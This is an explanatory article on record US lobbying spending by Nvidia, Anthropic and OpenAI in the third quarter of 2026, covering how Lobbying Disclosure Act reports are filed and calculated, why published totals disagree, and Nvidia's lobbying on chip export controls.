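# Record US lobbying spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026

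## The third-quarter 2026 lobbying reports and the law behind them

Lobbying means trying to influence a government decision by contacting the people who make it. It is legal in the United States, but the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires organisations that lobby the federal government, and the firms they hire, to register and to report every quarter what they spent or earned. The reports for July to September 2026 were due on 20 October. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported spending more on lobbying than in any earlier quarter.

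Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the exact amounts. Other accounts round them, including UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Verge. Rounding turns Nvidia's lead of $40,000 over Anthropic into one of $100,000. The two companies also use different accounting methods, so even the smaller lead may mean nothing. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

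| Company | Spending, July–September 2026 | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2,150,000 | $2.2 million |
| Anthropic | $2,110,000 | $2.1 million |
| OpenAI | $1,530,000 | $1.5 million |
| The three together | $5,790,000 | $5.8 million |
| Meta | – | $5.9 million |

So the three together spent slightly less than Meta alone. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the Project On Government Oversight, a nonprofit watchdog, gives their total as about $7.5 million, which is more than the companies' own reports add up to.

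The three companies' spending has grown in different patterns. Nvidia's rose by more than half between the second quarter and the third, but by only about an eighth over a full year. The company had already reported $1.9 million for the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Anthropic's spending has climbed more steadily. Its largest quarter of 2025 came to barely more than $1 million. It then spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and nearly $2 million in the second, as Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported in July. OpenAI first passed $1 million in a quarter at the start of 2026. It spent $2.22 million in the first half of the year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying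 Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), so its second-quarter spending was about $1.2 million and its third-quarter spending was roughly a quarter higher.

Nvidia designs the chips that run much of the world's AI, and it needs federal licences to sell its most advanced ones to some foreign buyers. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude and the programming tool Claude Code, and in June 2026 the government stopped it from offering a new model, Fable, because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and has a direct stake in how federal officials decide to test advanced models and in what information antitrust law lets competitors share. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, quoted by the Financial Times and then by PYMNTS, compared AI to semiconductors on export controls, to power and telecoms on construction, to defence on procurement, and to social media on liability.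 Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to a count by the nonprofit American Action Forum that the Project On Government Oversight cited.

These lobbying budgets are tiny relative to the companies' revenue, so a lack of money is evidently not what keeps them small. Nvidia (2026) announced revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July, and at that rate its $2.15 million in lobbying spending equals about three minutes of sales. Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion between July and September, according to CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* (2026), so Anthropic's lobbying spending equals about sixteen minutes of revenue and OpenAI's about twenty.

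### Who has to register and report

A company has to register only if someone who works for it is a lobbyist in the legal sense, which is narrower than the everyday one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as a person whom a client employs or retains for pay, who makes more than one lobbying contact for that client, and who spends at least 20 per cent of their working time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period.

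The contact test is easy to meet. Two calls on the same day to two different officials are two contacts. A call that breaks off and resumes later may count as one, but talks with the same official on different days normally count separately, and the second contact can come in a later quarter than the first. The time test is harder, even though "lobbying activities" include more than the contacts themselves. Research, planning and other background work also count if the person doing the work intends it at the time for use in a contact. The 20 per cent threshold applies to the time a person spends on one client. A full-time Nvidia employee reaches it with about a day of lobbying activities a week, and an outside lawyer who works ten hours for a client in a quarter reaches it with two hours.

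The same person must meet both tests to count as a lobbyist. The guidance gives the example of a law firm in which one lawyer makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15 per cent of her time for the client on lobbying, while a colleague spends 25 per cent of his time on it but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client, however much the client pays. A firm could deliberately divide its work this way to avoid registering.

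A lobbying contact is any spoken, written or electronic communication with a covered official, on a client's behalf, about one of the subjects that the Act lists, such as legislation, regulations, and federal contracts or licences. Asking for a meeting or about a bill's status is not a contact unless the caller is also trying to influence the official. The Act also excludes answers that the government compels, for instance by subpoena or civil investigative demand. Infobae reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 about safety incidents and privacy policies. The companies' replies to those subpoenas are not lobbying contacts.

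In Congress, the covered officials are members, their personal staff, and the staff of committees, party leaders and caucuses, which is nearly everyone a company would want to talk to. Coverage is narrower in the executive branch. It includes the president and vice president; everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President, including the White House policy councils; officials on the five levels of the Executive Schedule, from cabinet secretaries down; generals and admirals; and "Schedule C" employees, who are political appointees in confidential or policy-making jobs. Senior career managers are covered only if they hold one of these posts. A career official at the Department of Commerce may know more about an export licence application than any covered official, but a conversation with that career official about it is generally not a lobbying contact.

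Registration also depends on spending. Since 1 January 2025, an organisation with its own lobbyists has been exempt from registering if its lobbying expenses are $16,000 a quarter or less, and a lobbying firm has been exempt for any client that pays it $3,500 a quarter or less. Officials adjust both thresholds for inflation every four years. Companies that spend $1 million or $2 million a quarter far exceed both, but the definition of a lobbyist still determines whose names they have to list.

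An organisation has 45 days to register after it hires someone to make lobbying contacts, or after an employee makes a second lobbying contact, whichever comes first. It must then file a report on Form LD-2 within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The usual deadlines are 20 April, 20 July, 20 October and 20 January, with a short delay if the date falls on a weekend or holiday. Nobody can grant an extension, and the organisation must keep filing, even for quarters without lobbying, until it formally ends its registration. The organisation and each of its lobbyists also report political donations on a separate form twice a year.

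Filers submit the reports electronically to the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, who must put every report online. Their offices review the filings and write to the filer when something is missing or wrong, but they cannot punish anyone. The US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia enforces the Act. A filer who knowingly fails to correct a defect within 60 days of a notice risks a civil fine of up to $200,000, and one who "knowingly and corruptly" breaks the Act risks up to five years in prison.

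### One report, line by line

Nvidia filed its report for January to March 2026 on 20 April, the last day allowed. It is an in-house report, with Nvidia as both registrant and client (Nvidia, 2026), because a company that employs its own lobbyists counts as its own client. All filers use the same layout, and the numbered lines are easiest to follow in a printed copy such as Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter.

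In its third-quarter report, Nvidia entered $1,290,000 on line 13, which is for the expenses of organisations that lobby for themselves, and left line 12, which is for the income of lobbying firms, empty. The figure is an estimate, since the LDA contains no special bookkeeping rules. A filer whose expenses reach $5,000 only has to make a good-faith estimate and round it to the nearest $10,000, so all the exact figures for the third quarter end in four zeros. On line 14 Nvidia marked Method C, which means it calculated its expenses using the tax code's definition of lobbying rather than the LDA's own definitions (Method A).

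The form then has a separate page for each general subject. On each page, the filer picks a three-letter issue code from a fixed list (line 15), describes the specific issues (line 16) and marks the chambers and agencies that its lobbyists contacted (line 17). Nvidia used five codes.

| Issue code | What Nvidia listed | Bodies contacted |
|---|---|---|
| TRD (trade) | Chip Security Act, AI OVERWATCH Act, Remote Access Security Act, the defence authorisation bill for 2027, export control rules | House, Senate, Commerce, Treasury, National Economic Council, National Security Council, Office of Science and Technology Policy |
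| ENG (energy) | AI, quantum computing and energy | House, Senate, Energy, Office of Science and Technology Policy |
| LBR (labour and antitrust) | AI, competition policy, workforce development, research | House, Senate, Commerce, National Economic Council, Office of Science and Technology Policy |
| CPI (computer industry) | Chip design and manufacture, AI | House, Senate, Commerce, National Economic Council, National Security Council, Office of Science and Technology Policy |
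| DEF (defence) | Chip design and manufacture, AI | House, Senate, Defense |

Nvidia names bills only on the trade page, and all three concern who may obtain or use advanced American chips. On each of the other four pages, it noted that there was "no specific legislation introduced or pending" in the quarter. The two councils and the science office are part of the Executive Office of the President, so everyone who works in them is a covered official.

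On line 18, the filer must list its lobbyists and give the former post of anyone who was a covered official in the 20 years before starting to lobby for the client. Nvidia listed five people, four of whom had held such posts. Stewart Barber advised Republican Senator Saxby Chambliss, then worked for the US Trade Representative and in the White House until January 2021. Zachary Isakowitz held several posts at the Treasury in the same years and was later legislative director for Republican Congressman Michael McCaul. Flynn Rico-Johnson worked for two Democrats, Senator Amy Klobuchar and Congresswoman Doris Matsui, and, until June 2025, for a member of the Federal Communications Commission. David Shahoulian was chief counsel to Democratic Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren on the House Judiciary Committee and an assistant secretary of homeland security in 2021. Nvidia therefore has lobbyists who know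 the offices of both parties. The fifth lobbyist, Ned Finkle, who also submitted the report, has no former post listed.

But a blank in that column is weak evidence that a lobbyist never worked in government. A filer has to list a lobbyist's former posts only once for each client, in the first filing that names the lobbyist. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* lists seven lobbyists and no former posts, but some of the seven may still have worked in government.

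The remaining lines cover foreign entities with an interest in the issues (line 19), changes to the registration, and any convictions of the listed lobbyists for bribery, fraud and similar offences (line 29). Nvidia had nothing to declare on any of these lines.

### What the form leaves out

Quarterly lobbying reports do not show whether a company supported or opposed a bill. Nvidia listed the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act in the first quarter, and Anthropic listed both in the second, but the two filings do not show whether the companies were on the same side of either bill. Exame (2026) made the same point about the third-quarter reports, noting that finding a company's position on a measure requires checking its public statements and the documents on that measure.

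The report also doesn't show how much Nvidia spent on each of its five subjects, because the company only had to give a total for the quarter, which was $1,290,000. Most of the money may well have gone to trade, since the trade page has the only named bills and the longest list of agencies. But the list isn't enough to confirm this, because an agency appears on it whether it was contacted once or fifty times.

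Filers also don't have to name the officials they met or give the dates. A mark beside the National Security Council can mean contact with the national security adviser or with a junior aide. Nvidia listed all five of its lobbyists on all five pages, so readers can't tell which of them dealt with the Pentagon and which with the Treasury.

The descriptions on line 16 should, in principle, make up for some of this. According to the U.S. House of Representatives guidance, a bill number alone is not adequate, and members of the public should be able to see from the report which specific issue the client cares about. The model entry in the guidance names a bill, a title within it, and the provisions on environmental restoration. The actual filings are vaguer. Anthropic wrote "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence" for one bill after another, even for the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity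 Act, where the phrase adds nothing to the bill's name.

A company's report also omits some of the people involved. A chief executive who flies to Washington to see a cabinet secretary, but spends less than a fifth of his time on lobbying, is not a lobbyist under the Act. The company must include the cost of his trip in its total but does not have to name him. Lobbyists at outside firms are absent because each firm names its own people in a separate report for each client. BGR Government Affairs, a Washington lobbying firm, files such reports with Nvidia as the client. BGR reports what Nvidia pays it for lobbying as income, and Nvidia must also include that amount in the expenses it reports.

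## How a company arrives at the figure it reports

A company with its own lobbyists reports one amount for the quarter, so it has to decide how much of its ordinary payroll and office budget went to lobbying. Under Method A, which follows the LDA's own definitions, it starts by counting every hour that employees spend on lobbying activities, including employees who do too little to legally qualify as lobbyists. If a research assistant writes talking points for the chief executive's meeting with a Pentagon official, the company counts both people's time.

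Then it adds a share of its overheads. Guidance from the U.S. House of Representatives describes two ways to estimate that share. A company can ask its professional staff what percentage of their time they spend on lobbying, average the answers, and apply the result to its budget. If it lobbies out of a Washington office, it can instead count that office's entire budget, without time records. It then has to add any lobbying costs that other parts of the company paid, such as flying executives in for meetings.

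The company also adds everything it pays outside firms for lobbying, whether or not those firms have to register. Its total should therefore be larger than the fees its lobbying firms report. It also has to ask each trade association it belongs to what portion of its dues pays for lobbying, and include that portion. Dues count in the quarter when the company pays them, while other expenses count when it incurs them. A company that pays its annual dues in January will therefore report higher spending in the first quarter even if it lobbied no more than usual.

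Here is how this might work for an invented company with a small Washington office:

| Cost in the quarter | Full amount | Lobbying share | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists' pay and benefits | $400,000 | 75% | $300,000 |
| Research and support staff | $200,000 | 30% | $60,000 |
| Rent and other office costs | $100,000 | 60% (average for the payroll above) | $60,000 |
| Chief executive's time and travel | – | – | $9,000 |
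| Fees to outside lobbying firms | $210,000 | 100% | $210,000 |
| Trade-association dues | $120,000 | 35% | $42,000 |
| Total | | | $681,000 |

The company rounds to the nearest $10,000 and reports $680,000. Counting its whole Washington office instead would raise the total of the first three rows from $420,000 to $700,000 and the reported figure to $960,000. The company may report whichever figure it believes in good faith to be the closer estimate. The two figures differ by $280,000, which is seven times Nvidia's lead over Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026.

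### Method A and Method C

A business can avoid these calculations by using a number it already needs for its tax return. Section 162(e) of the tax code bars businesses from deducting certain lobbying costs, and under Method C, the company reports the total of those costs. Method B is a similar option for charities. The tax code and the LDA define lobbying differently, so the same quarter's work can produce different totals.

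| Activity | Method A | Method C |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying Congress | Counts | Counts |
| Lobbying the federal executive branch about legislation | Counts if the official is a covered official | Counts if the official may help to shape the legislation, whatever their rank |
| Lobbying the federal executive branch about regulations, licences or contracts | Counts for all covered officials, including lower-ranking political appointees | Counts only at the top: the president and vice president, White House staff, cabinet-level officials and their immediate deputies, and the two most senior people in each other agency of the Executive Office of the President |
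| Lobbying state and local governments about legislation | Does not count, except for work that the company also means to use in federal lobbying | Counts |
| Campaigns urging the public to contact legislators | Planning counts, but advertising fees do not | Counts, including advertising |

The third row matters most for Nvidia, which lobbies mainly on export controls. The Department of Commerce runs these through regulations and licences. If Nvidia discusses a licensing rule with an under secretary of commerce, the cost counts under Method A but usually not under Method C. Method C may therefore leave out much of Nvidia's most important lobbying. But it also includes the cost of any state lobbying and any public campaigns about legislation, which companies using Method C are not allowed to subtract. There is no way to tell which effect is larger without Nvidia's internal accounts.

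Nvidia used Method C in the first quarter of 2026, while Anthropic (2026) used Method A. A company that chooses a tax-code method must keep it for the whole calendar year, so neither could switch before the third quarter. Infobae confirms that Nvidia's third-quarter figure follows the tax code and that Anthropic and OpenAI used the LDA's definitions.

Nvidia's $40,000 lead over Anthropic is about 2 per cent of either company's total, so it makes little sense to rank Nvidia first. Because both figures are rounded, the difference between the original estimates could be anywhere from $30,000 to $50,000, and a single state lobbyist could cost that much in a quarter. It is safer to say that the two companies reported roughly equal amounts for somewhat different activities. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is more meaningful because it is much larger ($580,000) and both companies used Method A.

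### $5.79 million or $7.5 million?

The three companies' third-quarter reports add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight gives a total of about $7.5 million. Infobae attributed the $1.71 million difference to accounting methods.

That explanation doesn't work because the form shows only the result of a company's method. Nobody outside Nvidia could have converted its figure to Method A and added the difference to the total. The methods make the three amounts hard to compare, but the amounts still add up to $5.79 million.

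Double counting is a much better explanation. A search of the public database for every report that names Nvidia as the client returns Nvidia's in-house report and a separate report from each lobbying firm it hired. Adding them all up counts the firms' fees twice, because Nvidia has already included them in its own expenses. In the example above, counting the $210,000 in fees twice would turn a total of $680,000 into $890,000.

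The watchdog's total for the third quarter is $1.71 million, or 30 per cent, higher than the sum of the in-house reports. That is about the difference to expect if payments to outside firms were added to the in-house totals. Oprysko (2026) reported in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* that Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI paid them $330,000. Each amount was about a third of the company's own reported total, or slightly less. Microsoft paid a similar share, more than $772,000 out of nearly $2.4 million.

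The Project On Government Oversight found that the three companies' combined spending rose by 23 per cent between the second quarter and the third, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. Their in-house amounts for that quarter add up to less, about $4.4 million: $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

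| Quarter of 2026 | Sum of in-house reports | Watchdog's total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $4.42 million | about $6.1 million | about $1.7 million |
| Third | $5.79 million | about $7.5 million | about $1.7 million |
| Growth | 31% | 23% | almost none |

The in-house total rose by almost a third while the difference stayed nearly the same. This would be expected if the difference consists of fees to outside lobbying firms, which often charge a fixed monthly amount.

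Reports from individual firms show that such fees exist and roughly how large they are. Some come directly from lobbying filings and others from congress.wiki, a website that compiles those filings.

| Firm | Client | Period | Reported income |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGR Government Affairs | Nvidia | Fourth quarter of 2025 | $120,000 |
| The Vogel Group | Nvidia | Third quarter of 2025 | $40,000 |
| The Nickles Group | Nvidia | Four reports | $320,000 |
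| Aquia Group | Anthropic | Four reports | $240,000 |

The Vogel Group (2025) described its work in the same words Nvidia uses on the defence page of its own report. It also stated that no specific legislation was pending in "2025 Q1", although its report covered the third quarter. Someone had probably copied the text from an older report.

At these rates, BGR, Vogel and Nickles together would receive about $240,000 a quarter from Nvidia. Nvidia may have hired other firms as well.

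Judging by Infobae's figures, Nvidia pays all its outside firms a total of about $430,000 to $450,000 a quarter. Infobae puts Nvidia's spending for the first three quarters of 2026 at $6.04 million, while the in-house reports add up to $4.69 million. The difference is $1.35 million, or $450,000 a quarter. Growth rates give a similar estimate. Infobae reports that Nvidia's spending grew by 53.5 per cent between the second quarter and the third, while the in-house amounts grew by 72 per cent. Adding about $430,000 to each quarter's in-house amount brings the growth down to Infobae's rate.

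Nvidia's in-house spending would also have grown by about 54 per cent if the company had amended its second-quarter report from $1.25 million to $1.4 million. But that would raise its total for the year to only $4.84 million, still $1.2 million short of Infobae's figure.

This evidence does not quite prove that the watchdog counted the fees twice. If Nvidia's outside fees were about $430,000 in the third quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to account for the other $1.28 million. Together they paid outside firms $820,000 in the first quarter, so their fees would have had to rise by more than half. That is possible, since OpenAI's own reported total rose by about half over the same period, Anthropic's rose by 35 per cent, and Anthropic had been hiring more firms. Adding up the outside firms' reports for the third quarter would show whether the watchdog counted the fees twice.

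Outside firms' reports are useful for periods when a company had no lobbyists of its own. Anthropic's in-house registration dates from March 2024, but the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* counts $210,000 of lobbying in 2023. Anthropic has no in-house report for that year, so the money must come from outside firms' reports. Counting it is correct, but it is a mistake to keep adding those reports after the company starts filing its own.

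### Which company leads for the year, and other totals that disagree

The in-house reports show that Anthropic has spent more than Nvidia so far in 2026, $5.64 million against $4.69 million. Infobae states that Nvidia has spent the most of the three companies, but it seems to count outside fees twice for Nvidia and only once for Anthropic. Anthropic would still lead if both companies' fees were counted twice, because the $490,000 it paid outside firms in the first quarter alone would raise its total to $6.13 million, above Infobae's $6.04 million for Nvidia.

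The different methods make this comparison less certain, since Nvidia may have spent a lot on executive-branch lobbying that Method C leaves out. But to close the gap, that omitted spending would have to be $950,000 more than Nvidia's spending on state lobbying and public campaigns, which Method C counts.

Sources give at least three different totals for Nvidia's lobbying spending in 2025. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing Bloomberg, gives $4.9 million. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on the executive branch, gives $4.97 million, and Infobae gives $6 million.

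Amended reports may explain the small difference between the first two figures. A company that finds a mistake can file a corrected report, which replaces the original. Quiver Quantitative, a data service for investors, first listed Nvidia's report for the fourth quarter of 2025 at $1.44 million and later at $1.46 million. Nvidia also seems to have amended its first-quarter and third-quarter reports, judging by the codes that congress.wiki lists. Together, the corrections could account for the whole $70,000, although $4.9 million may just be a rounded figure.

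Corrections this small can't explain why Infobae's figure is as high as $6 million. Outside fees are again the most likely reason. They would come to about $1 million for the year. That is less per quarter than in 2026, as expected, because BGR and Vogel only started working for Nvidia in August 2025. Another possible error is adding an amended report to the original instead of using only the amended one, which would count an entire quarter twice.

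*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Nvidia's 2025 lobbying spending at seven times its 2024 spending. But Nvidia's current in-house registration took effect on 31 March 2025, so the 2024 figure probably includes only outside firms' income and omits any lobbying by Nvidia's own employees. Nvidia certainly expanded its lobbying in 2025, but part of the increase may be due to the company starting to report its own costs.

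Late filings can also change a total. On 21 July 2026, Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns for political reform, added $740,000 to its total for technology companies and trade associations after a report from TikTok's American joint venture appeared in the database. A total published the day after the deadline may therefore be too low, even if the arithmetic is correct.

The two second-quarter figures for Alphabet, Google's parent company, are harder to reconcile. Issue One gives $5.3 million, while other reports give $3.57 million. Axios put Google's spending at $2.9 million in the first quarter of 2026, and Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, summarising the Financial Times, gave about $6.5 million for the first half of the year. That leaves about $3.6 million for the second quarter, in line with the lower figure.

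Outside fees probably don't explain the difference here, because Issue One did not add them for Nvidia, Anthropic or OpenAI, whose figures match their in-house reports. Issue One may have included other companies that Alphabet owns, such as the self-driving car company Waymo, or it may have made an error. The lower figure fits better with Google's past spending. Alphabet spent $13.1 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, or about $3.3 million a quarter.

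### Costs that the figure leaves out

Advertising is probably the largest omission under Method A. If Anthropic or OpenAI ran television ads asking viewers to call their senators about an AI bill, it would have to count the cost of planning the campaign as part of its lobbying strategy, but not the cost of the airtime. Under Method C, Nvidia would have to count both. A $5 million campaign could therefore more than triple Nvidia's reported spending for the quarter while hardly changing Anthropic's.

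The Method A figures also exclude state lobbying, which matters because states have written their own AI laws. Nvidia has to include state lobbying under Method C, but its federal report does not separate it from federal spending. Some Nvidia shareholders have asked for this breakdown in a proposal published by ICCR, a coalition of investors. They also asked for the amounts Nvidia pays trade associations for lobbying. The shareholders complained that they currently have to search federal records and those of 50 states.

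Nvidia must include the lobbying share of its trade association dues in its total, but it doesn't have to state how much went to each association. It belongs to TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council, according to its government affairs policy. TechNet reports its lobbying expenses ($440,000 in the second quarter of 2026) without listing what each member paid. Adding the totals of companies and their associations together, as Issue One does, counts a small amount twice because both can include the same dues.

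An association must name any member that pays more than $5,000 a quarter towards its lobbying and also helps to direct that lobbying. U.S. House of Representatives guidance sets a fairly demanding test for the second condition. If an association has 20 members and exists largely to lobby, a company with a seat on its board counts as helping to direct the lobbying. But if the association has 1,000 members, lobbies only a little and leaves that work to a separate committee, a board seat isn't enough. A company could pay large dues to such an association and never appear in its lobbying reports.

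Policy research can fall outside the total too, depending on its original purpose. A paper on chip exports that Nvidia's staff write for a meeting at the National Security Council is a lobbying expense. The same paper may not count if they write it for publication and someone takes it to a meeting a year later. Tracking bills counts if the company expects to lobby on them, while a report to management on a finished campaign usually doesn't.

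A company's total includes the lobbying costs of people who fall below the legal threshold for a lobbyist, but the amount may be a poor guide to their influence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, where the Revolving Door Project argues that he can lobby the president personally. The LDA doesn't treat what a member says in the course of an official advisory committee's work as a lobbying contact. Even if Huang lobbied the president outside the council, Nvidia would only have to count his travel and a few hours of his pay, which could easily come to less than the cost of a junior lobbyist who spent the whole quarter emailing congressional aides.

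Election spending is mostly separate as well. The twice-yearly contributions report covers donations of $200 or more to federal candidates, party committees and leadership PACs (political committees that politicians use to support their allies). Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates directly, but a company can run a PAC that collects money from its employees, and the report includes that PAC's donations. It also covers payments for events that honour officials. It doesn't cover donations to super PACs, so a company can give one several million dollars without disclosing it in either of its lobbying filings. The super PAC reports the donation to the Federal Election Commission.

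Method C separates lobbying from campaign spending less clearly, because Section 162(e) denies deductions for both. A company that copied its entire tax total onto the lobbying report might therefore include some campaign money.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit that wants more regulation, told the Project On Government Oversight that AI companies are spending historic amounts on "lobbying, PR, and politics". The quarterly reports reliably cover only the lobbying.

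### Who checks the figure

The House and Senate offices that review the reports can spot a blank line or a missing page, but they have no access to a company's payroll or contracts. Their guidance also lacks the force of law, so its detailed rules on dues and outside fees are only the offices' interpretation of the Act.

Every year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, takes a random sample of lobbying reports and asks the filers for the records behind them. Its audits have generally found that most filers can support the income or expenses they reported, although some round their figures incorrectly or fail to list a lobbyist's former government jobs.

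Such an audit can catch a company that forgot to include a lobbying firm's invoice. It is much less useful for checking what share of their time employees spent lobbying, because the LDA requires only a reasonable system and an honest estimate. U.S. House of Representatives guidance recommends that companies keep supporting documents for at least six years, but it doesn't require timesheets. An auditor of the invented company could check its rent and invoices, but would have little reason to reject either $680,000 or $960,000.

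## Nvidia: export controls on AI chips

Nvidia spent very little on lobbying until recently. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* puts its spending at $90,000 in 2022. By 2024 it was $640,000. That matches the annual rate implied by Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*, which reports that Nvidia paid two outside firms $80,000 each in the first quarter of 2024. Nvidia's in-house lobbying reports, which begin in 2025, show the growth since then.

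| Period | Nvidia's in-house reports |
|---|---|
| First and second quarters of 2025 together | $1.56 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.90 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $1.46 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.29 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.25 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $2.15 million |

Another quarter as cheap as the second would bring 2026 to $5.9 million, compared with about $4.9 million in 2025.

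Nvidia spent the most on lobbying in the third quarter of both years. Congress works on the annual defence authorisation bill in summer and autumn, and in both years senators used it to try to restrict Nvidia's exports.

### The people who lobby for Nvidia

Three of Nvidia's five in-house lobbyists had already lobbied for other parts of the chip industry. Stewart Barber and David Shahoulian worked for Intel, and Zachary Isakowitz worked on supply-chain security for the Semiconductor Industry Association, according to the website Legis1. In June 2026 Nvidia hired Bruce Andrews to run its government relations. He had been Intel's head of government affairs and a senior Commerce Department official under President Obama, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA Hires Former Intel Executive Bruce Andrews To Lead Government Affairs*.

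Most of the people who lobby for Nvidia work for outside firms. Nvidia had seven lobbyists in 2024, 31 in 2025 and 34 in 2026, according to figures from the nonprofit OpenSecrets cited in 권's article *엔비디아, 역대급 로비에도…美 의회 대중 칩 규제 못 막을 듯*. CBS News gives 34 for 2025 and says they were on Nvidia's payroll. But the company's own report for early 2026 lists only five, so almost 30 must work for firms it hired.

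| Firm | Some of its lobbyists for Nvidia, with former posts |
|---|---|
| BGR Government Affairs | Dan Greenwood (White House and National Security Council legislative affairs); Joseph Lai (White House legislative affairs, legislative director to Senator Wicker); Erskine Wells (deputy chief of staff to Senator Wicker); Steven Pfrang (chief of staff to Representative LaHood) |
| The Vogel Group | Alex Vogel (chief counsel to Senate majority leader Bill Frist); Kathryn Hendrickson (White House, deputy chief of staff to the US Trade Representative); Stephen Borg (chief of staff to Representative Timothy Johnson) |
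| Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck | Nadeam Elshami (chief of staff to the House Democratic leader); John Reising (deputy chief of staff to the House Republican majority leader); Alice Lugo (chief counsel to Senator Bob Menendez) |

The posts in the first two rows come from BGR Government Affairs' report for the end of 2025 and from The Vogel Group's *Lobbying Registration* (2025). Legis1 describes the ten-person Brownstein team, which also includes an Edward Royce, presumably the former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

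These backgrounds fit Nvidia's needs. Roger Wicker, the Republican senator Lai and Wells worked for, chairs the committee that drafts the Senate's defence bill, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls. Nvidia hired BGR and Vogel a few weeks before senators published a defence bill in September 2025 with new limits on chip exports.

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, may be its most forceful advocate, though he isn't on its list of lobbyists. According to CBS News' unnamed sources, he often spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and to Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, sometimes several times a day. A former official accused him of shouting at staff and trying to intimidate them. Nvidia replied that Teter is forthright and respectful. Nvidia reports its lobbying spending under Method C, which usually leaves out the cost of lobbying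 officials of Kessler's rank about rules and licences.

Teter also sits on the board of the SIA, which spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025. A former SIA official told CBS News that Nvidia vetoed even a sentence acknowledging the government's national security concerns. Nvidia's *Public Policy Engagement* (2025) says that belonging to a trade association doesn't mean Nvidia agrees with its positions, but the former official complained that the SIA had come to repeat Nvidia's position on chip exports. CBS News puts the cost of the whole effort Teter helped run at nearly $10.5 million. Its 2025 figures for the SIA and Nvidia add up to less than $7 million, so the total presumably covers other years as well.

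In August 2026, Nvidia also set up a political action committee that eligible employees can give up to $5,000 a year for donations to candidates of both parties, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom*.

### What the controls do and what China is worth

A company that wants to export a chip above a set performance threshold to China must first apply for a licence from the Department of Commerce, which can refuse, approve the sale or attach conditions. Sales to China therefore depend heavily on where the threshold is set and on the attitude of whoever runs the department.

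The Biden administration began restricting AI chip exports in 2022. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it announced the AI diffusion rule, which limited how many advanced chips all but 18 countries could buy. Until then, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been careful in public. When an interviewer asked him about new restrictions in December 2024, he said his dealings with the administration had been "great", Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia openly attacked the diffusion rule, and the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

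In August 2025 the White House let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips in China in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) reported that in December Trump announced he would also allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, for a 25 per cent payment. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China still cannot legally buy.

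China now accounts for only a small part of Nvidia's business. The company made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips there between August and October 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. That is about 2 per cent of its $115 billion in revenue for the quarter (WAM, *Nvidia posts quarterly revenue of $115 billion, beating expectations*, 2026). Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 in China and tells investors to expect no revenue from the country. The $2.4 billion is more than a thousand times what the company spent on lobbying in the third quarter, but it understates what is at stake. Nvidia is mainly lobbying for the sales it could make if it were allowed to sell its best chips in China, and nobody has a reliable figure for those.

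Huang mainly argues that the controls don't work. He told reporters in December 2025 that they hadn't slowed China's progress in AI, and that Chinese customers would no longer accept deliberately weakened chips. Nvidia and AMD also argue that broad restrictions push China to develop its own chips faster and cause American companies to lose the market.

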